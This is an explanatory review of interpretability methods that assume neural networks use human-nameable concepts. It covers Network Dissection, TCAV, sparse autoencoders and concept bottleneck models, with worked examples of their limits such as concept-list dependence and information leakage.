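# Interpretability methods that assume neural networks use human-nameable concepts

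## What does it mean for a network to have a concept that people can name?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Many of its methods do this using concepts that people already have. For example, a researcher may look for the concept of stripes in an image classifier or king safety in a chess program, or write a short phrase describing what part of a language model responds to. These methods work only to the extent that the network categorizes things as people do. How closely it does so is an open question, and one that is hard even to ask without first settling what it would mean for a network to have a concept.

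### Neurons, layers and directions

A neural network consists of many simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the output of one layer is the input of the next. During training, an algorithm repeatedly measures the errors in the network's predictions and adjusts the weights to reduce those errors. People design this procedure, but they do not specify what the network learns from it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to work out the computations inside a network).

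A layer's activations are the numbers it computes for one input. Two neurons give two numbers, which can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper, and four thousand neurons give an arrow in a space of four thousand dimensions. An image classifier's activations for a photograph of a zebra are a long list of unlabelled decimals. Anyone who says the network has a concept has to connect that list with something people recognise.

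The simplest arrangement would be one neuron for each concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which one neuron fires only for the colour red, another for left-facing curves and another for dog snouts. Some neurons in real vision models come close to this, but in large language models it seems to be rare. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that seem unrelated. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) discusses one unit of an image classifier for which researchers had generated the pictures that activate it most. The pictures resembled cat heads, car fronts and the bodies of bees. Human observers find these things unrelated, but a neuron that responds to such a mixture could in principle track a single thing for which they have no concept.

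Researchers therefore often look for concepts in directions rather than in single neurons. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each concept has its own direction in the space of activations, called its concept vector, and the activations for an input are the sum of the vectors for the concepts present. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates this in two dimensions. If the vector for "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and the vector for "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], the activations for the sentence "dogs jump" are [2.6, 1.5]. To measure how strongly "dogs" is present, one multiplies the activations by the "dogs" vector entry by entry and adds the results. This gives 4.75 for "dogs jump". It also gives 0.66 for "jump" alone, even though "dogs" is absent, because the two vectors are not at right angles.

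Some networks do represent at least some concepts as directions. In a well-known result on word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in a language model, and when they strengthened it, the model's output kept returning to the bridge. This kind of intervention, in which researchers deliberately change an activation and observe the effect on the output, gives much better evidence than a correlation does. But researchers have also found representations that no single direction captures, and Barez and colleagues treat the linear hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

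A feature is a unit of what a network represents, such as a neuron or a direction, whether or not people have a word for it. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. A space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but if a network can tolerate small false readings like the 0.66 above, the number of usable directions grows exponentially with *n*. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon, because features that are rarely active seldom interfere with one another. It is still unproven whether superposition produces the polysemantic neurons of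 large language models, since such neurons can also arise in a network that has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

Researchers use the word "feature" loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions and the nodes of circuits (subnetworks that produce a particular behaviour) among its meanings. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) adds that the word can refer either to a component inside the network, which philosophers call the vehicle, or to what that component represents, its content. Routine statistics can be enough to find a vehicle, but describing its content usually means choosing a human word, which assumes that the network and people share concepts.

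### Three definitions of a concept

Defining a feature as a human-understandable property of the input would make the assumption true by definition. Elhage and colleagues considered this definition but rejected it because of cases like AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. If AlphaFold learned some important chemical structure, people might well not understand it at first, but it would be odd to conclude that the program had no feature for it.

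In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning information that helps with some task and includes nothing irrelevant. For example, a person who has grasped the concept of a beak can use it to pick out the beaks of birds. They test a candidate concept by trying to transfer it to another agent and checking whether that agent gets better at the task. The transfer need not involve words, and the other agent can be a program, so something may count as a concept even if no person understands it. Information that a network relies on would fail the test if nobody could isolate it and pass it on, however much the output depended on it.

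Barez and colleagues use a less demanding definition, in which a concept is a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts. "Dog" is one example. Another is the financial sense of "bank", which stays the same from sentence to sentence even though a reader needs the sentence to distinguish it from the side of a river. Barez and colleagues explicitly add that a concept need not have a natural human description. Shortly afterwards, however, they use "feature" for any representation that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept, so by this usage other concepts have no corresponding features. This may be only a slip, but it fits their observation that most interpretability research deals with concepts that people readily understand.

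Freiesleben, a philosopher of science, sets two conditions for a part of a model to represent a concept, but declines to say what concepts are. The part must activate when the input contains an instance of the concept (he calls this coactivation), and removing or manipulating the part must remove or change the role the concept plays in the prediction. For example, a part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds, and if without it the network can no longer solve addition problems it used to solve.

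Many published claims meet only the coactivation condition. Researchers linked as many as 37 units in one image classifier to the concept "airplane", counting units whose activity overlapped with the airplanes in the pictures by as little as 4%. A follow-up study of such concept units found that removing units reduced performance on a class of object by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben infers that the classifier would probably still recognise airplanes fairly well if all 37 were removed, and that the units therefore do not represent the concept. He seems right about the units, but the network may still have the concept, stored across many neurons, as he himself allows.

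His conditions are the most useful of the three proposals for judging a claim about a particular network, because they require an intervention. But they are hard to apply outside human concepts. Testing for "airplane" requires pictures that someone has sorted into airplanes and other things, and some expectation of what should go wrong when the concept is removed. For a concept that nobody holds, we have neither. The definitions from Schut and from Barez allow for such concepts but don't make them easier to recognise.

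### What people know and what machines know

Much of the discussion uses a diagram that Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, presented in a keynote at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2022. AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) describes the talk. The diagram has two circles, one for what humans know or have a representation for (H) and one for what machines do (M). The circles partly overlap, which creates three regions: concepts that both have, concepts that only humans have (H − M), and concepts that a machine uses but no human yet holds (M − H).

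Kim's example from that region is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which startled the commentators and helped AlphaGo win. In a later talk, *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023) said that people can perhaps make sense of that one move in retrospect, with pages of analysis, but they cannot recognise the other positions in which the same idea applies. She also criticised her field, including much of her own earlier work, for trying to fit everything a network does into the overlap because researchers had no access to the rest.

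The diagram doesn't show that H changes over time. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it, so "smartphone" was not a human concept a hundred years ago. A machine-only concept can move into the overlap as soon as one person learns it. The overlap may also be smaller than it looks. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) discuss the "sentiment neuron", a single activation that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. They would rather give it a new name, because calling it "sentiment" hides how the network's concept probably differs from what people mean by the word.

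Concepts also differ in how easily people can put them into words. Some already have a name, such as "house". Others have no name, but a speaker can describe them by combining known concepts. For example, no language has a word for the exact placement of the chairs around one particular table, and Hewitt and colleagues point out that such a word would rarely be useful, but a sentence or two can describe the arrangement. Still other concepts can be learned even though the learner's language has no word for them and a description doesn't fully convey them. Kim's example is the Korean *jeong*, an affection somewhere between liking and love, never romantic, which grows only with time. An English speaker can understand that description and still misjudge when the word applies. Kim says that to convey it properly she would have to explain a good deal of Korean culture. The difference between describable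 and merely learnable concepts is therefore one of degree.

Finally, there may be concepts that no human could learn. No one could give an everyday example of one, because anyone who understood the example would have learned the concept.

### Presence, coverage and expressibility

When somebody reports that a network "uses human concepts", the report may amount to any of three claims, which need different evidence.

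- The presence claim is that a network represents at least some human concepts.
- The coverage claim is that human concepts account for most of what matters in the network's computation.
- The expressibility claim is that people can put whatever a network represents into existing human words, at a usable length.

One well-tested concept is enough to establish presence, the claim that a network has at least some concepts people can name. Coverage is a claim about how much of the network's behaviour the known concepts explain, so it requires a measure of that proportion, and it can be true even if some behaviour remains unexplained. Expressibility is the claim that people can name everything the network represents, so a single representation they cannot name would refute it.

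The expressibility claim depends heavily on the words "at a usable length", because without a length limit, a complete printout of the network's weights would count as a description. Hewitt and colleagues grant that some description may exist for any concept, but say it could be long and cumbersome. They ask the reader to imagine having to spell out what a house is each time one came up. The same problem weakens the argument that the existing vocabulary must suffice because people often extend their knowledge by combining old words instead of coining new ones.

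Expressibility can be true even if coverage is false. For example, a network might mostly use combinations as arbitrary as the chair placement, which people could write down but do not hold as concepts.

An example that Freiesleben uses for another purpose shows how presence can be true while coverage and expressibility are false. A network that tells sweaters from shoes could rely on shoelaces and sweater pleats, as people might, and also on fine patterns of texture that are typical of sweaters but that people do not use. Suppose that it uses both, and that the texture decides the answer for nine pictures out of ten. A researcher who looks for shoelaces will find a direction for them, and removing it will change some of the answers, so the presence claim is true. Coverage is false, because the texture decides most of the answers. Expressibility is also false if the texture is a statistical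 regularity across hundreds of pixels that "woolly" or "knitted" only approximates and that no phrase of reasonable length describes precisely. The researcher could easily believe that she understood the network after testing for pleats and shoelaces and finding both.

Chess provides similar evidence. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from the activations of AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. This supports presence. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to dislodge) with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which drive its strong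 play, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65%. They read this as a drift towards alien representations, and it counts against coverage. But they tested only some concepts, and the deeper layers may still rely on other human concepts.

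## What can a method find if it starts from a list of human concepts?

In both chess studies, the researchers chose the concepts before they looked inside the network. Researchers who study image classifiers have often done the same. They start with a concept dictionary, which is a list of human concepts with labelled examples, and check where each concept appears in the network. Later work followed the pattern of two methods from 2017. Network Dissection finds the concept on the list that best fits each neuron. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV, measures whether a given concept influences a prediction.

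### Labelling neurons with Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) designed *Network Dissection* for convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier. Each neuron, which they call a unit, applies the same weights at every position in a picture. Its output for one picture is therefore a grid of numbers, called the activation map, with high values where the unit responded strongly.

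Their concept dictionary, Broden, merges five existing collections of labelled pictures. Its 1,197 concepts are objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours, and most are labelled pixel by pixel. Bau and colleagues merged the labels so that each corresponds to an English word. For example, a black pixel originally labelled "left front cat leg" counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". They left out concepts with fewer than ten pictures and words they considered too general, such as "machine" for a car.

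The method labels a unit in four steps:

1. Run every picture through the network, record the unit's activation map and enlarge the map to the size of the picture.
2. Find the value that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the image set. Positions above this threshold count as active.
3. For each concept, count the positions that are both active and labelled with the concept, and divide by the number that are active, labelled or both. This ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU. It is 1 if the two regions coincide and 0 if they never overlap.
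4. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, provided that this is above 0.04.

Suppose the image set had only 100 pictures of 100 squares each, or 10,000 squares in all. The unit would then be active on 50 squares, and three concepts might compare like this:

| Concept | Squares with the label | Also active | Active, labelled or both | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | 80 | 20 | 110 | 0.182 |
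| ceiling | 500 | 25 | 525 | 0.048 |
| car | 400 | 10 | 440 | 0.023 |

The method labels the unit "lamp". If the list had not included "lamp", the method would have chosen "ceiling", which also passes the cut-off, and the result would not have shown that a better word was missing.

The cut-off is low, since two regions of equal size with an IoU of 0.04 share only about 8% of their area. Freiesleben complains that even the best units shown reach only about 0.3, though equal-sized regions with that IoU share almost half their area. Bau and colleagues had already argued that a different cut-off changes how many units get labels but not which networks do better. That is a good defence of using the cut-off to compare networks, but it doesn't help establish whether a particular unit really detects lamps.

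Most units get no label. In a conference talk on the method, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) described results for AlexNet, an early network, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer, 81 passed the cut-off for some object, with 40 different labels among them. In a report on the project's website that also counts scenes, parts, materials and textures, MIT CSAIL's *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, 157 units in a layer of the same size have no label.

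A high share of labelled units can also be weak evidence that the units detect the concepts they are labelled with. MIT CSAIL's *166/384 units covering 20 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* describes a layer early in training in which 43% of the units meet the threshold, but the 19 highest-scoring units are all labelled "grass". They probably respond to something simpler, such as a fine texture, and grass is the closest available label. Bau and colleagues compare networks by the number of distinct labels, which does not increase when several units share a label.

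They also asked people to judge the labels. For units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of human-written ones as good descriptions of what activated the unit most. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. An extended version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), breaks these figures down by type of concept. For texture units in the last layer, raters accepted 39% of the automatic labels and 96% of the human ones. The comparison included only units that people could describe, so the problem lay in the dictionary or the matching. For example, people described one unit as "windows", but the method labelled it "chequered".

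A label can fit a unit's activations without the concept playing any part in the prediction. The follow-up study that Freiesleben criticised found mostly small effects when it removed units. Bau, Zhu and colleagues found much larger effects in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), where they first ranked the units by their importance to each class. In a scene classifier, the four most important units for recognising ski resorts had matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. The network could tell ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4% accuracy, and removing these four of the layer's 512 units cut that to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but barely changed accuracy over all scenes. With only those 20 units left in the layer, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%.

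This is good evidence for the presence claim, much better than overlap alone, but weaker evidence for the labels. Removing the "snow" unit shows that the unit matters, but it may matter because it also responds to things other than snow. The same network has an "airplane" unit with an IoU of 0.09. On a separate set of pictures, a simple threshold on this unit distinguished airplanes from other things with 85.6% balanced accuracy, which weights both groups equally. But only two of the 1,000 classes in that set are airplanes. If the classes are equally large and the unit errs equally often on both groups, it gives about 84 false alarms for every airplane it detects.

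### Testing a chosen concept with TCAV

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) starts from the concept instead. To test whether a classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, for example, a researcher collects photographs of striped things and a batch of random photographs. These need not come from the classifier's training data, and for some concepts 30 pictures were enough.

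She runs both groups through the network and records the activations at one layer. Then she trains a linear classifier, called a probe, to separate the two groups of activations. The probe's boundary is a flat surface in the space of activations. The concept vector for stripes is the direction perpendicular to that surface, pointing towards the striped side. Researchers also use probes on language models and game-playing programs.

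The next step is to find out whether moving a zebra picture's activations a little in that direction raises the network's score for "zebra". If *f*(*x*) stands for the layer's activations for picture *x*, *h* for the function that turns them into the zebra score and *v* for the concept vector with its length set to 1, the sensitivity is the directional derivative

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*.

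The gradient ∇*h* lists how fast the zebra score rises as each neuron's activation increases. Take a layer with two neurons and a stripes vector of [0.8, 0.6]. If the gradient for one zebra photograph is [2, −1], the sensitivity is 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.0, so more "stripes" would raise the zebra score. For another photograph the gradient might be [−1, 1], which gives a sensitivity of −0.2. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs with a positive sensitivity.

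Even a random set of pictures yields a vector, so a high score can be an accident. To check for this, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random photographs each time. They keep the concept only if the scores differ significantly from 0.5 in a t-test, since they would expect 0.5 if the concept had no consistent effect. In one layer of an image classifier, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test, while "striped" passed.

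The researchers also tested TCAV on a case where they could work out the right answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed on each, and varied how often the word was wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without words to see whether each had relied on the word or the image. The TCAV scores closely matched the results of this test. The researchers also showed 50 people saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a prediction. These people identified the more important cue only 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

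TCAV is therefore a good way to check a particular suspicion. Kim and colleagues found, for example, that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, a kind of aneurysm had a relatively high score for the mild grade, although doctors associate it with a more severe one. The network did often grade mild cases as moderate.

However, the scores are of little use for measuring coverage. A score of 0.9 for stripes means that the sensitivity to stripes is positive for 90% of the class's examples, not that stripes account for 90% of the prediction. The score does not depend on how large each sensitivity is, and dozens of concepts could score 0.9 for the same class.

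The vector may also represent something other than the intended concept. In Freiesleben's example, the basketballs are the only orange things in a set of basketball pictures, so the vector might represent "orange". The significance test does not rule this out, because it varies the random pictures but keeps the concept pictures the same. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", pinstripes came first, presumably because of the suits in the CEO pictures.

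### How the list shapes the result

Both methods need someone to think of the concept first. As Freiesleben points out, TCAV cannot reveal which non-human concepts a network relies on, because the researcher would have to supply examples of them. Network Dissection examines every unit, but Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit will score badly if it matches a human concept that Broden lacks. Some units in their gallery are hard to describe in a single word. One responds to both horses and dogs, and another to white ellipsoids and jets.

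A unit may get no label because its concept is an ordinary one missing from the list, because its concept is machine-only, because it carries a small part of a concept spread over many units, or because it does nothing useful. The results look the same in every case. Yet Zhou and colleagues define interpretability as the degree of alignment with human-interpretable concepts, so by their measure a unit that perfectly tracked a machine-only concept would be uninterpretable.

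An experiment by Bau and colleagues shows how much Network Dissection can miss even when the concepts are on its list. They applied a random rotation to the outputs of 256 units, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. Network Dissection then found 80% fewer distinct concepts. But the rotation destroys no information, and a network that reverses it in the next layer makes exactly the same predictions as before. Bau and colleagues reasonably conclude that training tends to align individual units with concepts. It also follows that a concept can be fully available to the network even when Network Dissection fails to detect it.

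The labels a method gives to neurons depend on the pictures it uses as well as on its list of concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled neurons in one scene classifier using two parts of Broden separately, ADE20k and Pascal. Of the 123 neurons labelled with both, 60 received very different labels. Neuron 239 was labelled a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. Another neuron's label changed from "tent" to "bus". A neuron's score for the other collection's label was usually below 0.04, which suggests that polysemanticity doesn't explain most of these differences.

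TCAV did no better. For 32 concepts that were reasonably common in both collections, Ramaswamy and colleagues computed one concept vector from each collection. The average cosine similarity between the two vectors was 0.078, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. For "rock" it was −0.024, although both vectors separated pictures with rocks from pictures without them quite well. This is possible because a space with many dimensions has many flat surfaces that separate the same two groups. Finding one such surface shows that the layer contains information about rocks, but not that the network uses the corresponding vector to represent them.

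The collections differ in what they depict, which probably explains much of the disagreement. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of those in ADE20k. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using pictures that resemble the network's training data, but admit that few suitable collections exist. They tested each method in only one setting, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings.

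They also question whether networks could use the listed concepts as the explanations suggest. Explaining "bathroom" in terms of toilets and showers assumes that the network recognises these first. But when they trained simple classifiers on a network's activations, the concepts in Broden were much harder to learn than the scenes those concepts were supposed to explain. On a scale where 100% is perfect, the median score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, "toilet" 39.9% and "shower" 18.8%. The network may recognise the room as a whole, or from cues that aren't on the list, and toilets may just tend to appear in the same images.

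A longer list of concepts would leave out less, but people find long lists harder to use. In an experiment with 125 participants, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that people recognised 72% of the concepts present in a picture when they had 8 to check, and 57% when they had 32. With 8 concepts, participants predicted the network's answer correctly 65% of the time, compared with 60% for those who saw only example pictures.

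### Attempts to escape the list

One repair keeps the dictionary but lets labels combine its entries, as in "lamp OR candle" or "water AND NOT blue". *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (2021) describes the usual procedure. The search starts with the single concepts that have the highest IoU, combines each with every concept in the dictionary, keeps the best results and repeats until the formulas reach a set length. If "candle" covers 10 further squares in the example above, 8 of them active, then "lamp OR candle" has an IoU of 28/112, or 0.25, compared with 0.182 for "lamp".

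Combining concepts greatly extends what a label can express. Broden's 1,197 concepts yield more than 700,000 labels of the form "A OR B" alone. A combination could describe the unit that responds to cat heads, car fronts and bees, at least as a mixture. But no formula can separate two pixels that carry the same labels. If every pixel of a sweater is labeled "sweater", "wool" and "red", no combination of those labels can pick out the part of the weave with a fine pattern, even if the unit responds only to that pattern. The improvement in IoU is also partly automatic. The search keeps the best shorter formulas as candidates, so allowing longer ones can never lower the score on the same pictures.

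A more radical fix is to let an algorithm find the concepts. With clustering, the researcher cuts pictures into patches, groups the patches that produce similar activations and looks at each group. With factorisation, an algorithm rewrites the activations for many pictures as combinations of a smaller number of recurring directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. None of these methods needs a list of human concepts to find candidates, so in principle they can pick up machine-only concepts.

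Methods that learn directions without a list of human concepts often still use one to name the results. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), researchers used an algorithm to learn 512 directions in an image classifier, then scored them with Network Dissection, still with the cut-off of 0.04. Of these, 407 passed, with 269 different labels, including 165 scenes, 66 objects and 22 textures. That is a much higher share than for AlexNet's individual units, which suggests that directions match human concepts better than neurons do. However, any concepts that the network uses but humans don't could be among the 105 directions without a label, or among the 407 labelled ones if their labels fit only loosely.

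Discovered concepts also depend on the assumptions of the algorithm. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, note that the same sparse autoencoder can recover very different concepts from the same data if training starts from different random numbers. They also give a small example of why data alone may not determine the concepts. Suppose a network's activations take only two values, *u* and *v*, each half the time. One possible explanation is that two equally common concepts exist, one that always produces *u* and one that always produces *v*. Another is that a common concept, present three quarters of the time, produces *u* in two cases out of three and *v* in the third, while a rarer concept always produces *v*. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, but under the first, *v* identifies the concept with certainty, while under the second,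 either concept is equally likely to have produced it. Squires and Ravikumar work out which extra assumptions would leave only one answer, though a real network may not satisfy them.

Open-vocabulary labelling replaces the annotated pictures with a model trained on pictures and their captions. This model can score how well any phrase fits a picture, so a researcher can try thousands of phrases on the pictures that most activate a unit, without anyone outlining objects by hand. This removes the limit of 1,197 concepts, but every label is still a human phrase. The image-text model also has to recognize the pattern that the unit responds to. If captions never mention a particular weave, the method will probably label a unit that responds to it "knitwear".

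In *OPTIMUS-Prime*, Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026) do without names and define a concept as whatever information activates a neuron, whether or not people can interpret it. They argue that concepts in the middle layers of a network rarely match human ones. Their method looks for a set of neurons whose activations guarantee a prediction, where dropping any neuron would lose the guarantee. Suppose the network's score for "cat" minus its score for "dog" is 3*a* + *b* − *c*, where the activations *a*, *b* and *c* lie between 0 and 1. If *a* is 1, the difference is at least 2 whatever *b* and *c* are, so *a* alone guarantees that "cat" scores higher than "dog".

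This method doesn't use a dictionary of concepts, so a concept that only the machine uses is as likely to appear in the set as any other. The guarantee requires bounded activations, which many modern networks lack, and it applies only to neurons, which people can't readily understand. Hoarau and colleagues show the result by tracing the chosen neurons back to the picture and displaying a heatmap. A bright patch on a sweater shows where the evidence was, but not whether the fold, the colour or the weave mattered.

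## What happens when a network is forced to reason through named concepts?

When Network Dissection leaves a unit unlabelled, it cannot show whether the unit detects an ordinary concept missing from the list or one that only the machine uses. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by choosing the concepts before training and building a network that has to use them. If that network does as well as an ordinary one, the listed concepts are apparently enough for the task. That would support the coverage claim only indirectly, because an ordinary network might solve the same task differently.

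### Concept bottleneck models

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) resize one layer of an ordinary network so that it has one neuron for each concept on a list. They train each of these neurons to predict its concept, and the later layers receive only these predictions.

Their best-known example uses 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The list has 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a bird has black wings. An attribute predictor turns each photograph into 112 scores, and a species predictor works out the species from those scores. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts:

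- **Independent:** the attribute predictor learns from photographs and the species predictor learns from the true attribute values. The researchers connect them only afterwards.
- **Sequential:** the attribute predictor learns first, and the species predictor then learns from its scores.
- **Joint:** both learn at once, by minimising the species error plus λ times the attribute error. A small λ gives priority to the species.

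| Model | Species correct | Attributes correct |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 96.6% |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 96.6% |
| Joint | 80.1% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary network | 82.5% | 90.7% (using probes) |

The attribute figures overstate how well the model predicts attributes, because roughly nine in ten attribute values are "no". But the joint model comes within 2.4 percentage points of the ordinary network at identifying species. It also relied less on the background. When Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto one kind of background for training and a different kind for testing, the joint model identified 51.8% of the birds and the ordinary network 37.3%.

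The design also lets users correct concepts at test time. If the model misses a bird's black wings, a user can change the wing-colour score and the species predictor recalculates its answer. Koh and colleagues simulated a user who always knows the true values and corrects related attributes together, such as all the wing colours. Accuracy on the birds improved substantially, but only after the simulated user corrected several groups, and the independent model improved most. In a second task, grading arthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

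The bird result is probably too favourable, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge, because real users make mistakes. The original annotations were also noisy, so the researchers used a majority vote to give all birds of a species the same attribute values. Correcting enough attributes therefore comes close to telling the model the species.

### How a wing-colour score can reveal the species

The scores in a bottleneck are usually continuous numbers, and a continuous number can carry more information than its name suggests. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose that a model has only one concept, "black wings", and must distinguish three equally common species:

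| Species | Black wings? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Crow | yes | 0.95 |
| Blackbird | yes | 0.75 |
| Gull | no | 0.10 |

A cut-off of 0.5 on the score classifies every bird's wings correctly. A species predictor given only the true yes-or-no label for the wings could identify the gulls but would have to guess between crows and blackbirds, so it would be right two thirds of the time. A species predictor given the score can use a second cut-off at 0.85 and be right every time. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the accuracy a model gains over the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts. Here the leakage is 33 percentage points.

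Suppose a user sees the score of 0.75 for a blackbird, notices that its wings are plainly black and changes the score to 1. The new score is above 0.85, so the answer changes from "blackbird" to "crow", which is wrong even though the user was right about the wings.

Joint training encourages this kind of spacing between scores because the spacing helps reduce the species error. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) tested for it by training x-ray models with a single concept each. Predicting the grade from the true value of that concept gave typical errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts, so they must have been passing other information about the x-ray through the one score. Independent models did about as well as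 the true values, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only scheme that works as intended.

Leakage can also occur when the part of the model that predicts the concepts is not trained on the final task. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a sequential model to tell odd from even handwritten digits using two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They had removed every four and five from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no" and a predictor using those values could only guess. The model was right 69% of the time. Its concept scores depended on how much each image resembled a four or a five, and this resemblance was informative about the other digits.

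Even meaningless concepts can help a network predict the right answer. Mahinpei and colleagues divided images of four digits at random, called each division a concept, and again used the concepts to predict whether a digit was odd or even. With 100 such concepts, accuracy was 92% using the continuous scores and 78% using the true yes-or-no values. Rounding scores to 0 or 1 would therefore reduce leakage, but a long enough list of concepts can carry unintended information even in yes-or-no form.

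Another experiment used three independent yes-or-no concepts, and the correct answer was "yes" if at least two were present. The bottleneck included only two of them. Those two agree half the time, which settles the answer. The rest of the time a model that knows only their true values has to guess, so it can reach at most 75% accuracy. A jointly trained model exceeded 90% because each of its two concept scores also carried information about the missing concept.

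### Incomplete lists or machine-only concepts?

High accuracy from a leaky bottleneck is poor evidence for coverage, because the accuracy may come from leaked information rather than the named concepts. A better test is to suppress the leakage and see how much accuracy remains. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) did this in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, using a penalty that pushes each score towards a value determined by its concept alone. In our example, the penalty would push crows and blackbirds towards the same score.

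The bird model received attributes from only 12 of 27 groups. Despite the missing groups, a standard bottleneck model identified 77.6% of the birds, about the same as the ordinary network's 77.4%. With the strongest penalty, accuracy on the birds fell to 73.5%, while accuracy on the attributes fell only from 96.3% to 95.8%. The effect was much larger on computer-generated scenes, where the listed concepts were nearly useless for recognising an object's shape. The standard bottleneck model still recognised the shape every time, but with the strongest penalty its accuracy fell to 30%.

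These results suggest that the listed concepts are incomplete. They don't show that the network uses concepts people can't name, because the researchers deliberately left out nameable attributes. The concept missing from Mahinpei's experiment was just as easy to name. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that incomplete lists are the normal case, since labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. On this view, leakage mostly indicates that the list is missing concepts.

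Bad labels can have a similar effect. Using saliency maps, Margeloiu and colleagues found that the score for "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird. They suspect that the maps may be unreliable here, but the labels could also explain the result. Every bird of a species is given the same wing pattern label, so a network can predict the label well by recognising the species. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* that a bird photographed from behind may still be labelled "striped breast". A network can only predict that label correctly by using something other than the breast.

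Accuracy can also fall because concepts are hard to predict from the image. In the x-ray task, radiologists use the ten concepts to assign the grade, and the true values of those concepts predict it with an error of only 0.16. The bottleneck models had errors of 0.42 to 0.44, and the ordinary network did no better. The ten concepts are nearly sufficient to predict the grade, so most of the bottleneck models' error comes from predicting the concepts.

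One could separate these explanations by adding well-labelled concepts until a model without leakage stopped improving. A large remaining gap would be much better evidence against coverage. Long lists of concepts are easy to make, since a language model can suggest attributes for each class and an image-text model can then label the pictures. Espinosa Zarlenga reports that models built this way still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. This is some evidence against coverage, but the lists may still omit nameable concepts, and the automatic labels may be wrong.

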